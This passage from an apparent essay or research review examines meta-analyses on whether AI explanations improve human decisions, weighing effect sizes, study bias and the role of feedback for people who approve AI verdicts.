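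This doesn't show that explanations improve judgement. The analysis compares different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks or in how good the AI was. Its authors describe this part as exploratory. If the AI was usually right, explanations could also have produced the result just by persuading people to agree with it.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) comes closest to comparing a monitor's verdict with and without a rationale. Haag combined experiments with about 7,700 participants in which some people saw an AI's advice alone and others saw the same kind of advice with an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore one who didn't only about 52 or 53 times in 100.

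Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Most of the explanations studied highlighted influential factors or showed similar cases, so written arguments from a modern language model might have a larger effect in either direction. The estimate also averages results for right and wrong advice, so it could look the same even if people did much less independent checking.

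Few of the experiments gave people much chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had one session, 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. With explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, although the 95% interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

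Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone, and no study assigned feedback at random. Other differences between the studies may therefore explain part of the contrast. But people plausibly need to see an explanation fail before they learn which ones to doubt. If so, planted cases might train approvers as well as test them, provided the company told them afterwards which cases they had missed and what was wrong with the rationale.
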